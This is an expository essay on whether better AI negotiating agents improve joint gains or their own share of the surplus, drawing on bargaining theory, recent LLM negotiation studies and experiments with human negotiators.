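# Joint Gains or a Larger Share: What Better AI Negotiating Agents Are Better At

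## The two skills and how to tell them apart

Negotiation is a discussion in which two or more parties with partly conflicting interests look for terms they will all accept. Companies have begun to hand some of this work to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text). These agents read the other side's messages, make offers and accept or reject terms without a person approving each step. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. Such suppliers may soon have agents of their own, and two programs would then settle the terms.

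An agent can do well for its owner in two ways. Integrative skill is the ability to find terms that raise a deal's total value to both sides, and to reach agreement when one is possible. Distributive skill is the ability to take a larger share of a given total, at the other side's expense. If a firm earns more from its contracts after replacing its agent with a newer model, its earnings alone do not show which skill improved. The question is which of the two grows as models become more capable.

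Researchers who study cooperation among AI systems care which skill improves because distributive skill only moves value from one party to another. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which presents a benchmark based on a variant of the board game Diplomacy, calls for test environments in which skilled play draws more on abilities that promote cooperation among all players than on other abilities. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that some abilities that help agents cooperate also help them coerce, so not every ability fits neatly into one group.

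### Where the distinction comes from

The terms "distributive" and "integrative" come from the study of labor relations. In 1965 Richard Walton and Robert McKersie published *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*, which drew on transcripts of talks between unions and employers. Walsh's *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years* recounts that McKersie also debriefed a United Automobile Workers official after the union's internal meetings. The book divides negotiation into four "subprocesses". Two concern relationships: how the parties shape each other's attitudes, and how each side reaches agreement internally. The other two, distributive and integrative bargaining, concern the terms of the deal.

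Walton and McKersie restated the theory a generation later in *Negotiating Transformation* (Cutcher-Gershenfeld, McKersie and Walton, 1989). In their account, distributive bargaining divides a fixed sum, mainly by building power and convincing the other side that one has it. Integrative bargaining looks for common or complementary interests, mainly by exchanging accurate information. Their case studies include both. At one International Paper plant, management wanted to phase out the premium for Sunday work. The union treated the premium as a matter of principle, and the talks deteriorated in ways that neither side had expected. After Xerox announced that it would subcontract about 150 jobs, it agreed with its union to give a team of hourly employees six months to look for savings. The team found more than the $3 million needed to keep the work in house. Its plan required changes to work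 rules and to the company's accounting, which the two sides then settled in collective bargaining.

Few negotiations are purely of one type. Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar (2015), in *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management*, complain that many later writers turned a spectrum into a choice between a good method and a bad one, a ranking Walton and McKersie never made. Their 1965 book also describes a "mixed" strategy, in which a negotiator first enlarges the joint gain and then tries to claim as much of it as possible. Fells (1998), in *Overcoming the Dilemmas in Walton and McKersie's Mixed Bargaining Strategy*, describes the difficulties of this strategy. Searching for gains may be impossible to separate from dividing them. A negotiator who expects a contest at the end has reason to hold back information at the start, and one who appears to cooperate may be waiting for a chance to claim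 more.

The distinction's other common wording, creating value and claiming value, comes from David Lax and James Sebenius's 1986 book *The Manager as Negotiator*. The University at Buffalo's teaching guide *Creating & Claiming Value* (2022) quotes their central thesis, that there is a tension "between cooperative moves to create value and competitive moves to claim it". Sebenius later proposed retiring the older labels. According to Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club*, an exchange between two legal scholars, his reason is that people wrongly apply the labels to issues. A sum of money, for example, is not distributive in itself, because the parties can link it to another issue and both gain.

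In the same exchange, John Lande, one of the two scholars, questions whether information-sharing and joint gains always go together. He describes a labor grievance in which an employee, a union and a company had little direct communication about their interests and still reached a settlement that seemed to satisfy all three. His sample was small, but the caution also applies to AI agents. A polite agent that asks about the other side's needs may add nothing to the value of the deal, and an agent with a tough manner may close good deals that a softer one would miss. It is safer to judge both skills by what each side received compared with what it would have had without a deal.

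### Bargaining over one price

The simplest case is a sale. Suppose the owner of a used car will take no less than $6,000 and a buyer will pay no more than $8,000. These limits, beyond which each would do better without a deal, are their reservation prices. The range between them is the zone of possible agreement. The joint surplus, which is the two sides' total gain compared with having no deal, is $2,000. If they settle at $7,500, the seller gains $1,500 and the buyer gains $500. Each side's surplus share is the fraction of the joint surplus it gets, so the seller's is 75% and the buyer's is 25%.

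*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general form. If a buyer with reservation price *b* and a seller with reservation price *s* agree on a price *p*, the buyer gains *b − p* and the seller gains *p − s*. The gains add up to *b − s* whatever the price, so haggling within the zone changes only how they are divided.

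Negotiators commonly use anchors and hardball tactics to move the price. An anchor is an opening number that pulls the final terms towards itself, such as an asking price of $9,500 for the car. Hardball tactics are extreme openings, threats, ultimatums and refusals to concede, used to raise one's own share. They risk an impasse, where the negotiation ends without a deal even though one could have benefited both parties. An impasse over the car would cost the two parties a combined $2,000.

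A completed sale can be a failure in two ways. The first is the individually irrational deal, which leaves one side worse off than no deal. If the buyer is talked into paying $8,300, he loses $300 and the seller gains $2,300. The joint surplus is still $2,000, so a researcher who looked only at totals would record a success. The second occurs when the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum. Any price then leaves at least one side worse off, so the right result is no sale, which does not count as an impasse. Bergemann and colleagues include such cases and separately measure whether an agent respects its own reservation price, how large a share it obtains, and how often it closes deals. The benchmark *TERMS-Bench* (2026) also includes cases with no possible agreement, which makes a high deal rate alone an unreliable sign of skill.

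### Bargaining over two issues

Most contracts settle more than a price, and the additional terms allow the parties to raise the total value of the deal. Suppose sides A and B have to settle two issues, X and Y, and can give each issue to one side or divide it. All of X is worth 80 to A and 20 to B. All of Y is worth 20 to A and 80 to B. Without a deal, both get 0.

| Deal | A gets | B gets | Total | A's share |
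|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Each issue split in half | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| A takes X, B takes Y | 80 | 80 | 160 | 50% |
| A takes X and 30% of Y, B takes the rest | 86 | 56 | 142 | 61% |
| Each side takes 70% of its preferred issue and 30% of the other | 62 | 62 | 124 | 50% |

Splitting both issues evenly gives each side 50, but if A takes X and B takes Y, each side gets 80. This kind of trade, in which each side gives way on the issue that matters less to it, is called logrolling. Neither side needs to be generous to agree to it, but at least one has to discover that their priorities differ, and each may know only its own at first.

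Now suppose A, having secured X, also demands and gets 30% of Y, which is worth 6 to A and 24 to B. A rises to 86, B drops to 56, and the total falls from 160 to 142. The new deal is still on the Pareto frontier, because neither side can do better without the other doing worse. A study that checked only whether agents reach the frontier would therefore miss the loss of 18. If B instead kept all of Y and paid A 15 in cash, A would have 95 and B 65, and both would be better off than if A took 30% of Y. Claiming a larger share therefore reduces the total when the claimant takes it in something the other side values more, but not when the claimant takes it in money.

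Whether A should make the demand depends on the risk of losing the deal. If A can be sure of 80 without it, the demand raises A's expected result only when the chance of agreement is above 80/86, or about 93%. At exactly that chance, A still expects 80, but B expects only 52 and the expected total falls to 132. Because A's expected result is unchanged, A's results alone would not show this loss.

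B can make the matching demand for 30% of X. If both sides make their demands and still reach a deal, each ends with 62 instead of 80. But as long as the deal goes through, each side does better by demanding, whatever the other does. It gets 86 instead of 80 if the other asks for nothing extra, and 62 instead of 56 if the other demands too. Lax and Sebenius called this the Negotiator's Dilemma. Tactics for claiming value undermine its creation, and a negotiator who concentrates on creating value is open to exploitation.

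### Three factors

The example contains everything needed to separate the two skills. A negotiator's expected payoff is a product:

**expected payoff = chance of agreement × joint surplus × own share**

Integrative skill raises the chance of agreement and the joint surplus, and distributive skill the agent's share of that surplus. If B accepts A's demand nine times in ten, A's expected payoff is 0.9 × 142 × 0.606, or about 77, which is less than the 80 that A could have had. The three factors are not independent, since A's attempt to get a larger share lowered both the chance of agreement and the joint surplus.

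Let *q* be the chance of agreement, *S* the joint surplus and *s* the share that goes to A. Then A expects *q × S × s* and B expects *q × S × (1 − s)*. These payoffs add up to *q × S*, so the average payoff of the two sides is half of *q × S* however they divide the surplus.

If every agent in a market improves by the same amount, the average share stays at one half, because any share one agent gains comes from its counterpart. Average payoffs can then rise only if more negotiations end in agreement or the agreements are worth more. A firm that upgrades alone may still profit by taking a larger share from the firms it deals with, but it should expect to lose that advantage once they upgrade too.

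When negotiations differ in size, the share in the formula should be the fraction of the total surplus that the agent collected, not the average of its shares in each deal. A seller who takes 90% of a deal worth 10 and 10% of a deal worth 90 has an average share of 50% but has collected only 18 out of 100, so the formula should use 18%. The measure of joint surplus similarly depends on how delay is treated. Liang and Xu found that their agents captured 95.4% of the best possible surplus if the length of the talks is ignored, and 66.2% if each further round makes the deal worth less. They chose the rate of that loss and announced it to the agents, so they treat the lower figure as a stress test and don't claim that it measures actual losses from waiting.

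### What each kind of experiment can reveal

Experiments often measure capability by capability tier, a model's place in its developer's range (small, middle or flagship). This measure is rough. Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in three tiers, but their lowest tier consists of models from an earlier generation, so moving up from it means switching to a model that is both bigger and newer.

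In self-play, the same model takes both sides of the negotiation. Comparing self-play results across successive model tiers shows whether the chance of agreement and the joint surplus change. It cannot test distributive skill, because any improvement in one side's ability to claim value is matched by the other side. Self-play does produce a share for each role, which is easy to mistake for a measure of skill. In Liang and Xu's self-play negotiations, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Because each model negotiated against itself, these shares describe how it behaves as a buyer and as a seller under those prompts.

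Testing whether a stronger model wins a larger share requires pairing unequal models and comparing the result with self-play. Liang and Xu did this in a separate block of 480 negotiations between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5.2 selling, a GPT-5-mini buyer obtained 35.2% of the surplus and a GPT-5.2 buyer obtained 37.9%. The GPT-5-mini buyer fell nearly 15 points short of an even split, but about 12 of those points came from the buyer's role and fewer than 3 from the weaker model. Pairings across developers are harder to interpret because models from different companies also differ in bargaining style, which may affect shares as much as capability does.

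What the agents negotiate over also limits the findings. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), two agents haggle over the price of a single item. Each has a private reservation price, redrawn for every trial, and the buyer's is always higher than the seller's. In each round, both agents submit an offer and a message at the same time. Any deal captures the whole joint surplus and a failure to agree captures none of it, so the only integrative skill in such a game is closing the deal. Price-only games cannot show logrolling, because the agents have nothing to trade against the price.

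A contract with two terms is enough to measure the two skills separately. Liang and Xu's agents negotiate an order quantity *q* (no longer the chance of agreement) and a total payment *T*. The buyer's profit is its expected sales revenue minus *T*, and the seller's is *T* minus the cost of making *q* units. *T* cancels when the two profits are added, so the quantity alone sets the joint surplus and the payment only divides it. A researcher can therefore use *q* to measure skill at creating joint gains and *T* to measure skill at winning a larger share.

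Logrolling appears only when the sides rank several issues differently, as A and B do. Experiments with such issues can also separate knowing what the other side wants from acting on it. In the multi-attribute bargaining experiments of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents often inferred their partner's preferences accurately and early but seldom used them to trade concessions. Requiring the agents to phrase each proposal as a package, with something given and something asked, made the offers easier to read but did not improve the results.

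## What bargaining theory predicts when negotiators improve

Economists usually model bargaining by asking what fully rational negotiators would do, so their results describe the limit that improving AI agents could approach. That limit depends on what the negotiators know about each other and whether they can bind themselves to a position.

### Bargaining with full information

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two people can expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He assumed that both are highly rational, that each knows the other's preferences and that they are "equal in bargaining skill". He set three conditions for the outcome. The two never settle on a deal if another would give both more. If their positions are symmetric, they gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen does not change their choice. The only outcome that meets all three conditions is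 the one with the largest product of the two gains.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, but without money, giving Jack the ball is a way to raise his gain. If the numbers were dollars and the two could pay each other, Bill would keep the ball, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and a payment of $5 from Bill to Jack would leave each with $9. In general, Nash found that bargainers who can pay in money choose the deal with the largest total and divide the gain equally.

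Nash assumed that agreements are efficient and negotiators are equally skilled, so his model cannot show what happens when efficiency or relative skill changes. Later versions drop the assumption of equal skill and give each side a weight. A side with a weight of 0.6 gets 60% of a sum of money. If the weights represent skill, a more skilled side gets a larger share, but the total stays the same.

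Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model adds a procedure. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum, and each round of delay makes the sum worth less to them. A discount factor of 0.9 means that $100 in the next round is worth $90 now. Call the two sides' discount factors δ1 and δ2. Let *x* be the share that side 1 gets when it proposes, and *y* the share that side 2 gets when it proposes. Side 1 needs to offer only what side 2 could get by refusing and proposing in the next round, so *x* = 1 − δ2*y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − δ1*x*. Combining the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

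**x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)**

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6%. If its own factor rises to 0.95, it gets 69.0%. Side 2 accepts at once in both cases, because waiting would not bring it more. A more patient negotiator therefore gets a larger share, but the total stays the same. If both factors rise to 0.99, the advantage of proposing first nearly disappears, and the first proposer gets 50.3%.

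In this model, skill can raise the joint surplus only by removing mistakes, such as rejecting an offer the agent should have accepted, which wastes a round. Because the model predicts a single outcome, researchers can use it as a benchmark for the deals that AI agents reach. The model may predict human bargaining poorly, since the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* list experiments that raise unresolved questions about both Nash's and Rubinstein's theories.

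### Private reservation prices

Negotiators seldom know each other's limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the sale of one object when each side knows its own reservation price but only the likely range of the other's. They proved that if the two ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The proof assumes that both sides act in their own interest, that either can refuse to take part, and that nobody subsidizes the sale.

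Myerson and Satterthwaite's result covers every bargaining procedure, including open-ended conversation. Whatever the rules, one can imagine a mediator who asks both sides for their limits and then plays their strategies for them. If either side could gain by lying to the mediator, its strategy would not have been its best one to begin with. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore needed to consider only procedures in which honesty is each side's best choice.

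The used car example shows why such procedures fall short. The buyer's limit is $8,000 and the seller's is $6,000. If the price rose with his reported limit, the buyer would report a lower one. To make honesty his best choice and still complete every worthwhile sale, the mediator has to charge him the lowest price at which the sale would go through, $6,000. For the same reason, it has to pay the seller $8,000, which leaves a $2,000 gap that someone must cover. Entry fees large enough to cover it would drive away buyers and sellers who expect to gain little.

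Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the case in which both reservation prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Making every worthwhile sale would take an average subsidy of 1/6 per negotiation, which is as much as the sales are worth. Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a sale only if the buyer's reservation price exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

A game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied reaches this bound. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, a seller with limit *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with limit *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If *s* is 0.40 and *b* is 0.60, the seller asks for 0.517, the buyer offers 0.483, and they miss a deal worth 0.20 in total. If *b* is 0.70, the buyer offers 0.55 and they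 trade at 0.533.

The best procedure yields an average gain of 9/64, which is 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible 1/6, but it ends in impasse in 7 out of 16 cases where a deal would have helped both sides. The loss is small because the failed deals are the least valuable ones, so the impasse rate alone is a poor measure of how much value negotiators lose. Agents that capture less than 27/32 of the possible gain have room to improve. Once they reach that share, more skill does not raise the average gain as long as the theorem's conditions hold.

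Those conditions do not always hold. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, several studies have established that trade also approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. Letting the two sides vary the amount traded does not remove the problem. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found for one class of preferences that the expected outcome is still biased towards no deal.

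Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, dropped the assumption that traders are in equilibrium and let them reason only a limited number of steps about each other. The earlier results largely held, but a trading procedure could now also exploit predictably wrong beliefs. Differences in skill can therefore matter in a way that the original theorem excludes.

Greater bargaining power on one side can reduce the two sides' combined gain. Suppose the seller can name a single final price, with limits spread evenly between 0 and 1 as before. A seller with a limit of 0.40 will ask for 0.70, and a buyer with a limit of 0.65 will leave. Compared with the midpoint game, the seller's average gain rises from 0.070 to 0.083, the buyer's falls from 0.070 to 0.042, and together they capture 75% of the possible gains instead of 84%. The seller's advantage depends on the buyer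 believing that the price is final.

### Commitment

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), examines how a negotiator can make a price final. It deals with the "distributional" aspect of bargaining rather than the "efficiency" aspect, the search for mutual gains. Any price between the buyer's and seller's limits is better for both than no sale. Each side would therefore retreat from its position rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. The advantage goes to a negotiator who visibly cannot retreat.

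His example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows this and would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale, the buyer gets his price. The bet adds no value to the deal, but it gets the buyer a larger share by removing one of his own options.

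An agent can serve the same purpose. Schelling describes a buyer's representative whose board has authorized up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A spending limit in an AI agent's instructions would work this way only if the seller could check it, rather than rely on the agent's word, and the owner could not quickly change it.

Schelling also denied that intelligence or debating skill is always an advantage. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as a truly stubborn one, and a threat does not work on someone who cannot understand it. If both sides can make binding offers, whoever does so first wins. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and the sale fails. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 formal model of this idea, both sides can try to commit before they know how much they would lose by backing down, so two rational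 negotiators can end up holding incompatible positions.

Linking issues makes logrolling possible, but it can also be a claiming tactic. Schelling imagines two projects that each cost 3. Each is worth 2 to A and 4 to B, only one party can carry out each project, and the parties cannot pay each other. If they treat the projects separately, B carries out both, so B gains 2 and A gains 4. If B can credibly threaten to abandon both unless A does one, A agrees because it still gains 1, and B gains 5. The total gain is 6 in both cases, but an observer who saw each side take on one project might mistake the result for a mutually beneficial trade.

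### When both sides get better at playing hard

A hypothetical game shows what can happen when both sides get better at claiming a larger share. Two negotiators can share 100, and they choose at the same time whether to bargain hard or soft. If both bargain soft, each gets 50. If only one bargains hard, that negotiator gets *h* and the other gets 100 − *h*. If both bargain hard, they reach no deal and each gets 0.

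If *h* is 70, a negotiator should play hard against a soft opponent, to get 70 instead of 50, and soft against a hard one, to get 30 instead of 0. In the symmetric equilibrium, each plays hard with probability (*h* − 50)/50, which makes the other's expected payoff the same for either choice.

| What a hard negotiator gets from a soft one (*h*) | Chance that each plays hard | Chance of impasse | Average payoff to each |
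|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

If better hardball tactics raise *h* from 70 to 80 for both sides, each still gets, on average, half of whatever the two divide. But impasses rise from 16% to 36%, so the average payoff falls from 42 to 32.

Being the only one who improves can also hurt. Suppose A can now get 80 from a soft B, while B can still get only 70 from a soft A. In the new mixed equilibrium, each plays hard half the time and a quarter of the negotiations fail. A gets 40 on average and B gets 35. A's share of the value they divide has risen from 50% to 53%, but A earns 2 less than before.

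These results depend on both sides choosing at the same time and being unable to retreat. If one side can commit first and the other sees it, the second side gives way and there is no impasse. The two sides then share the full 100, but the side that committed gets *h*. The game also has two equilibria in which one side always plays hard and the other always plays soft. These also avoid impasse, provided both sides know which role each has.

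Making an impasse less damaging does not necessarily help the negotiators. Suppose *h* is 70 and two hard negotiators eventually reach a poor deal worth 20 each instead of getting 0. Playing hard is now less risky, so each does it two thirds of the time, and the average payoff drops from 42 to 36.7. If the poor deal were worth more than 30 each, hard bargaining would always be the better choice. The contract over X and Y was such a case, because each side did better by making its demand, whatever the other did.

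Limiting negotiators to two styles is another simplification. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), both sides choose how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. The only equilibrium is an even split, unless one side is more averse to risk, in which case that side gets less.

### The negotiator's dilemma

In these games the sum is fixed, and the hard part is agreeing on how to divide it. When the parties must first discover how to enlarge the sum, the conflict over shares also affects what they tell each other. This is the core of the dilemma Lax and Sebenius described, in which revealing one's priorities helps both sides find a better deal but also shows the other side what to ask for.

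In the contract over X and Y, suppose the two sides split both issues and get 50 each if neither reveals anything. A then tells B that it cares mostly about X. B could answer honestly, and each would get 80. B could instead pretend to care just as much about X, and "concede" most of it in return for all of Y. If B keeps 30% of X, A gets 56 and B gets 86. A has been exploited but still gets more than 50. If B keeps half of X, A gets 40 and B gets 90, so A would have done better to stay silent.

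If A expects B to take less than 37.5% of X, A gains by being open even when B is dishonest. If A expects B to take more, it has to weigh the risk of meeting a dishonest partner against the 30 it would gain from an honest one. Greater skill at misrepresenting priorities can therefore reduce joint gains even in talks where nobody lies, because negotiators who fear such lies reveal less.

An agent good at inferring the other side's priorities from its offers could find the trade even if nobody disclosed those priorities. It could also use these inferences to decide how much of X to demand.

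### Abilities that serve both skills

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* defines coercion as getting something from others through threats or force, and describes how three cooperative abilities also help an agent coerce others. An agent that understands others can see where they are vulnerable. To communicate well when interests conflict, an agent has to learn to send messages that others take as honest, which a deceiver must also be able to do. Binding commitments make threats credible as well as promises.

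If the seller in the sale with private reservation prices knew the buyer's limit exactly and could make a final offer just below it, every worthwhile sale would go through. The parties would capture all of the possible gains instead of 84%, but almost all of the gains would go to the seller, and the buyer would end up with less than before. The same ability would raise both the seller's integrative and distributive skill.

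*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* also offers a reason for optimism. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as gains in share do when every agent in a market improves, while gains in cooperative ability add up. The paper makes this claim most strongly for coercion that only transfers wealth. In the hard/soft game, when both parties get better at claiming, the effects on their shares cancel out, but they still lose value through impasse. The paper suggests looking for abilities that favor cooperation. The ability to write contracts that need everyone's consent may be one, since a single party cannot use them to impose a threat. The ability to communicate through non-binding talk may be another, because an agent can ignore the talk if it doesn't help.

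A further reply is that even selfish agents have reason to learn integrative skill, the ability to enlarge the joint surplus. In the formula for expected payoff, a 10% increase in joint surplus is worth as much to an agent as a 10% increase in its own share. The other side also has no reason to resist a larger surplus if it gains too. A selfish agent should therefore want to find issues the two sides can trade.

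This reply establishes a motive to find joint gains, but agents may not act on it. A selfish agent may gain more by finding the trade and then claiming most of its value. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, tested simple learning programs in games where each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Left alone, the programs learned to defect with high probability, but they learned to cooperate once Baumann added a "planning agent" that handed out rewards and punishments. In some games, cooperation lasted after he switched the planner off, and in others it needed continued intervention. These programs were much simpler than language models, so the experiment is weak evidence about how far capability helps. It does show that learning from one's own rewards can lead away from joint gains.

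Intelligence also does not settle which efficient deal the parties should choose. Baumann lists different notions of fairness and incompatible beliefs among the obstacles to cooperation. In a joint project, one company may think both should gain equally, while the other thinks whoever invested more should gain more. Even if both know every deal on the Pareto frontier, they can end up with no deal if each commits to the one it considers fair.

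## What studies of human negotiators show

In theory, more capable negotiators could produce either more joint surplus or less, and much depends on how they use their ability. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades, usually by assigning students roles in a mock negotiation. Because the researchers write the roles, they know both sides' interests and can judge how good the deal was. They can also test participants' ability beforehand, which makes these experiments the closest human counterpart to comparing AI models of different capability.

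### Mental ability and the price

Barry and Friedman (1998), in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, tested whether mental ability helps in both kinds of bargaining. They measured the ability of graduate management students with the GMAT, a business school admission test scored from 200 to 800.

In one experiment, 184 pairs of students negotiated the unit price of an industrial commodity. The seller could accept no less than $10 and the buyer could pay no more than $35, which left $25 to divide. A small part of each student's course grade depended on the result. Four pairs failed to agree. In the others, buyers gained $12.82 on average and sellers $12.18.

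The correlation between students' test scores and their gains was close to zero, at 0.09 for buyers and 0.02 for sellers. A buyer who scored 55 points higher than another paid about 50 cents less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 160 students in each role, a true correlation above roughly 0.25 is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a weak one.

Temperament mattered more than ability. In 34 pairs, a markedly outgoing student faced a markedly reserved one. The average price was $18.01 when the outgoing student was the seller and $23.07 when the outgoing student was the buyer. Outgoing students did worse at the start because their counteroffers stayed closer to the other side's opening offer. Once Barry and Friedman controlled for the opening offers, being outgoing was no longer associated overall with gaining less.

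### Mental ability and the joint gain

Barry and Friedman's other experiment had more room for joint gains. Forty-nine pairs of students, playing a mall developer and a large store, negotiated a clause on how freely the store could use or sublet its space. They had to invent the terms themselves, such as when restrictions would end and which uses the contract would rule out. Six pairs reached no agreement.

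The 43 agreements consisted of contract language with no prices to add up, so two doctoral students who did not know the purpose of the research rated each one from 1 to 7 for its value to the developer, its value to the store, and how fully it served both sides' interests. The sum of a pair's test scores correlated at 0.40 with the agreement's combined value and at 0.50 with the rating for serving both interests. Combined value averaged 8.94 for pairs in which both negotiators scored at or above the median, 7.97 for mixed pairs, and 7.50 for pairs in which both scored below it.

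The benefit of the developer's ability went to the store. The developer's test score correlated at 0.50 with the store's result and at −0.26 with the developer's own, although the second figure could be chance. Barry and Friedman's explanation is that a smarter negotiator understands what the other side wants and can provide it at little loss to itself, but cannot get more in return. In terms of the payoff formula, the developer's ability raised the joint surplus and, if anything, lowered the developer's share. However, the store's ability had no clear relation to either side's result, so the pattern may be specific to the developer's role in this one exercise.

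The mall experiment is also weaker evidence than its correlations suggest. Both test scores were available for only 38 of the pairs that agreed, so the true correlation behind the 0.50 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The raters had to fit their scores to a fixed bell-shaped curve, so the scores rank the deals but don't measure how much more a good one was worth. They also scored only completed deals. Barry and Friedman point out that people with certain traits may get better agreements but reach them less often, and their data cannot show whether ability has that effect.

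The two experiments differ in more than the chance of joint gains. In the price negotiation, the instructions told the students their goals and limits, which left them little to work out. Barry and Friedman suggest that their result applies to bargaining that depends mostly on nerve and tactics, such as buying a used car. Intelligence may well help more when a negotiator has to estimate the other side's limit from scattered clues, and the negotiator would use it to claim value.

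### Other evidence on ability

Later research has not settled the question. In the study *Sense and sensibility*, participants played an employee and a recruiter, and general mental ability had no relation to the outcome. Negotiators who were good at recognizing emotions reached deals with a higher combined gain, but here too the benefit went to their counterparts, who earned more.

Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, pooled the results of many studies and found that mental ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits all predicted negotiation results on more than one measure. The measures included a negotiator's own economic gain, the joint gain, and each side's satisfaction. The associations were stronger in field data than in the laboratory. Researchers had long agreed that personal characteristics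 hardly affect negotiation results, a view that Sharma and colleagues traced to an early review based on limited data.

Sharma and colleagues' analysis is better evidence that ability matters than any single classroom exercise, but it does not confirm that ability helps only with joint gains. When several issues are open, a correlation between ability and a negotiator's own gain does not show whether ability helped the negotiator increase the joint gains or claim a larger share.

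Test scores may also miss much of what makes people good at negotiating. According to the Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues divided nearly 150 MBA students into groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with every other member of the group, in a different exercise each time. A student who did well against every partner probably had a lasting advantage, rather than just good luck or a weak opponent. Individual differences accounted for 46% of the variation in results, whereas a correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1%. Some people seem to be reliably better negotiators, but it is much harder to say which trait makes them so. *Individual differences in negotiation* (Elfenbein, 2021) still describes the findings on particular traits as relatively weak.

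The human evidence therefore gives modest support to the idea that ability helps mainly with joint gains. In a fair-sized sample, ability hardly affected how negotiators divided a known range of prices, but this was tested in only one simple task. The evidence that ability increases joint gains comes from 38 pairs, and at least one other experiment found no such effect.

### Why people miss joint gains

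Many of the gains that people miss take little ingenuity to find. A job candidate and a recruiter may both want the candidate to work in the same city, yet each assumes the other wants a different one. They may treat the location as a concession that one of them has to make, or even compromise on another city that neither likes. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, trace such errors to missing information, too little communication and the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. They cite, among other research, a 1990 study by Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie.

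A negotiator who discovers that both sides want the same thing can use that knowledge to claim a larger share. If the candidate names the preferred city first, the recruiter learns that they agree. The recruiter can then pretend to be reluctant, "give in" on the city and ask for a lower salary in exchange. The candidate still gets the city, but has given up salary for something the recruiter wanted anyway. This is one way making the first offer can backfire.

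Negotiators who don't trust each other can still find joint gains without disclosing their priorities outright. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, studied offers that cover several issues at once. In the contract over X and Y, side A could propose two packages, one in which it takes X and leaves Y to B, and another in which the parties split both. If B prefers the first package, A learns something about B's priorities without having to trust what B says. B could still pretend to dislike a good package to get a better one, but it would have to turn down offers it would like to accept.

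It is unclear whether one skilled negotiator in a pair is enough to improve joint gains. In the mall negotiation, the higher of the two test scores in a pair correlated at 0.40 with how well the deal served both sides, which suggests that one able person can improve it. Imai and Gelfand (2010) found a different pattern in negotiations between Americans and East Asians. They measured cultural intelligence, a person's ability to deal with people from other cultures, a week before the talks, and then coded the transcripts of 124 negotiators. Those with higher scores took part in more sustained exchanges of information about interests, and these exchanges predicted higher joint profit even after allowing for mental ability and personality. The amount of this exchange depended more on the lower-scoring member of the pair than on the higher-scoring one. If AI agents follow this pattern, a firm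 that upgrades its agent will see little improvement in joint gains until its counterparts upgrade theirs.

### Goals and opening offers

A negotiator's target has a clearer effect on the price than ability does. Barry and Friedman asked the students afterwards what price they had been aiming for, and more ambitious targets went with larger gains (the correlation was 0.57 for buyers and 0.60 for sellers). Students may have adjusted their memories to fit the result, but experiments that set the goals in advance found a similar effect. Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner (2020), in *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations*, combined many such studies and found that harder goals raise a negotiator's own result whether or not the talks have room for joint gains. Making the goal more specific had no such effect. An owner can give an AI agent an ambitious target in one line of its instructions,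 so this advantage doesn't require a better model.

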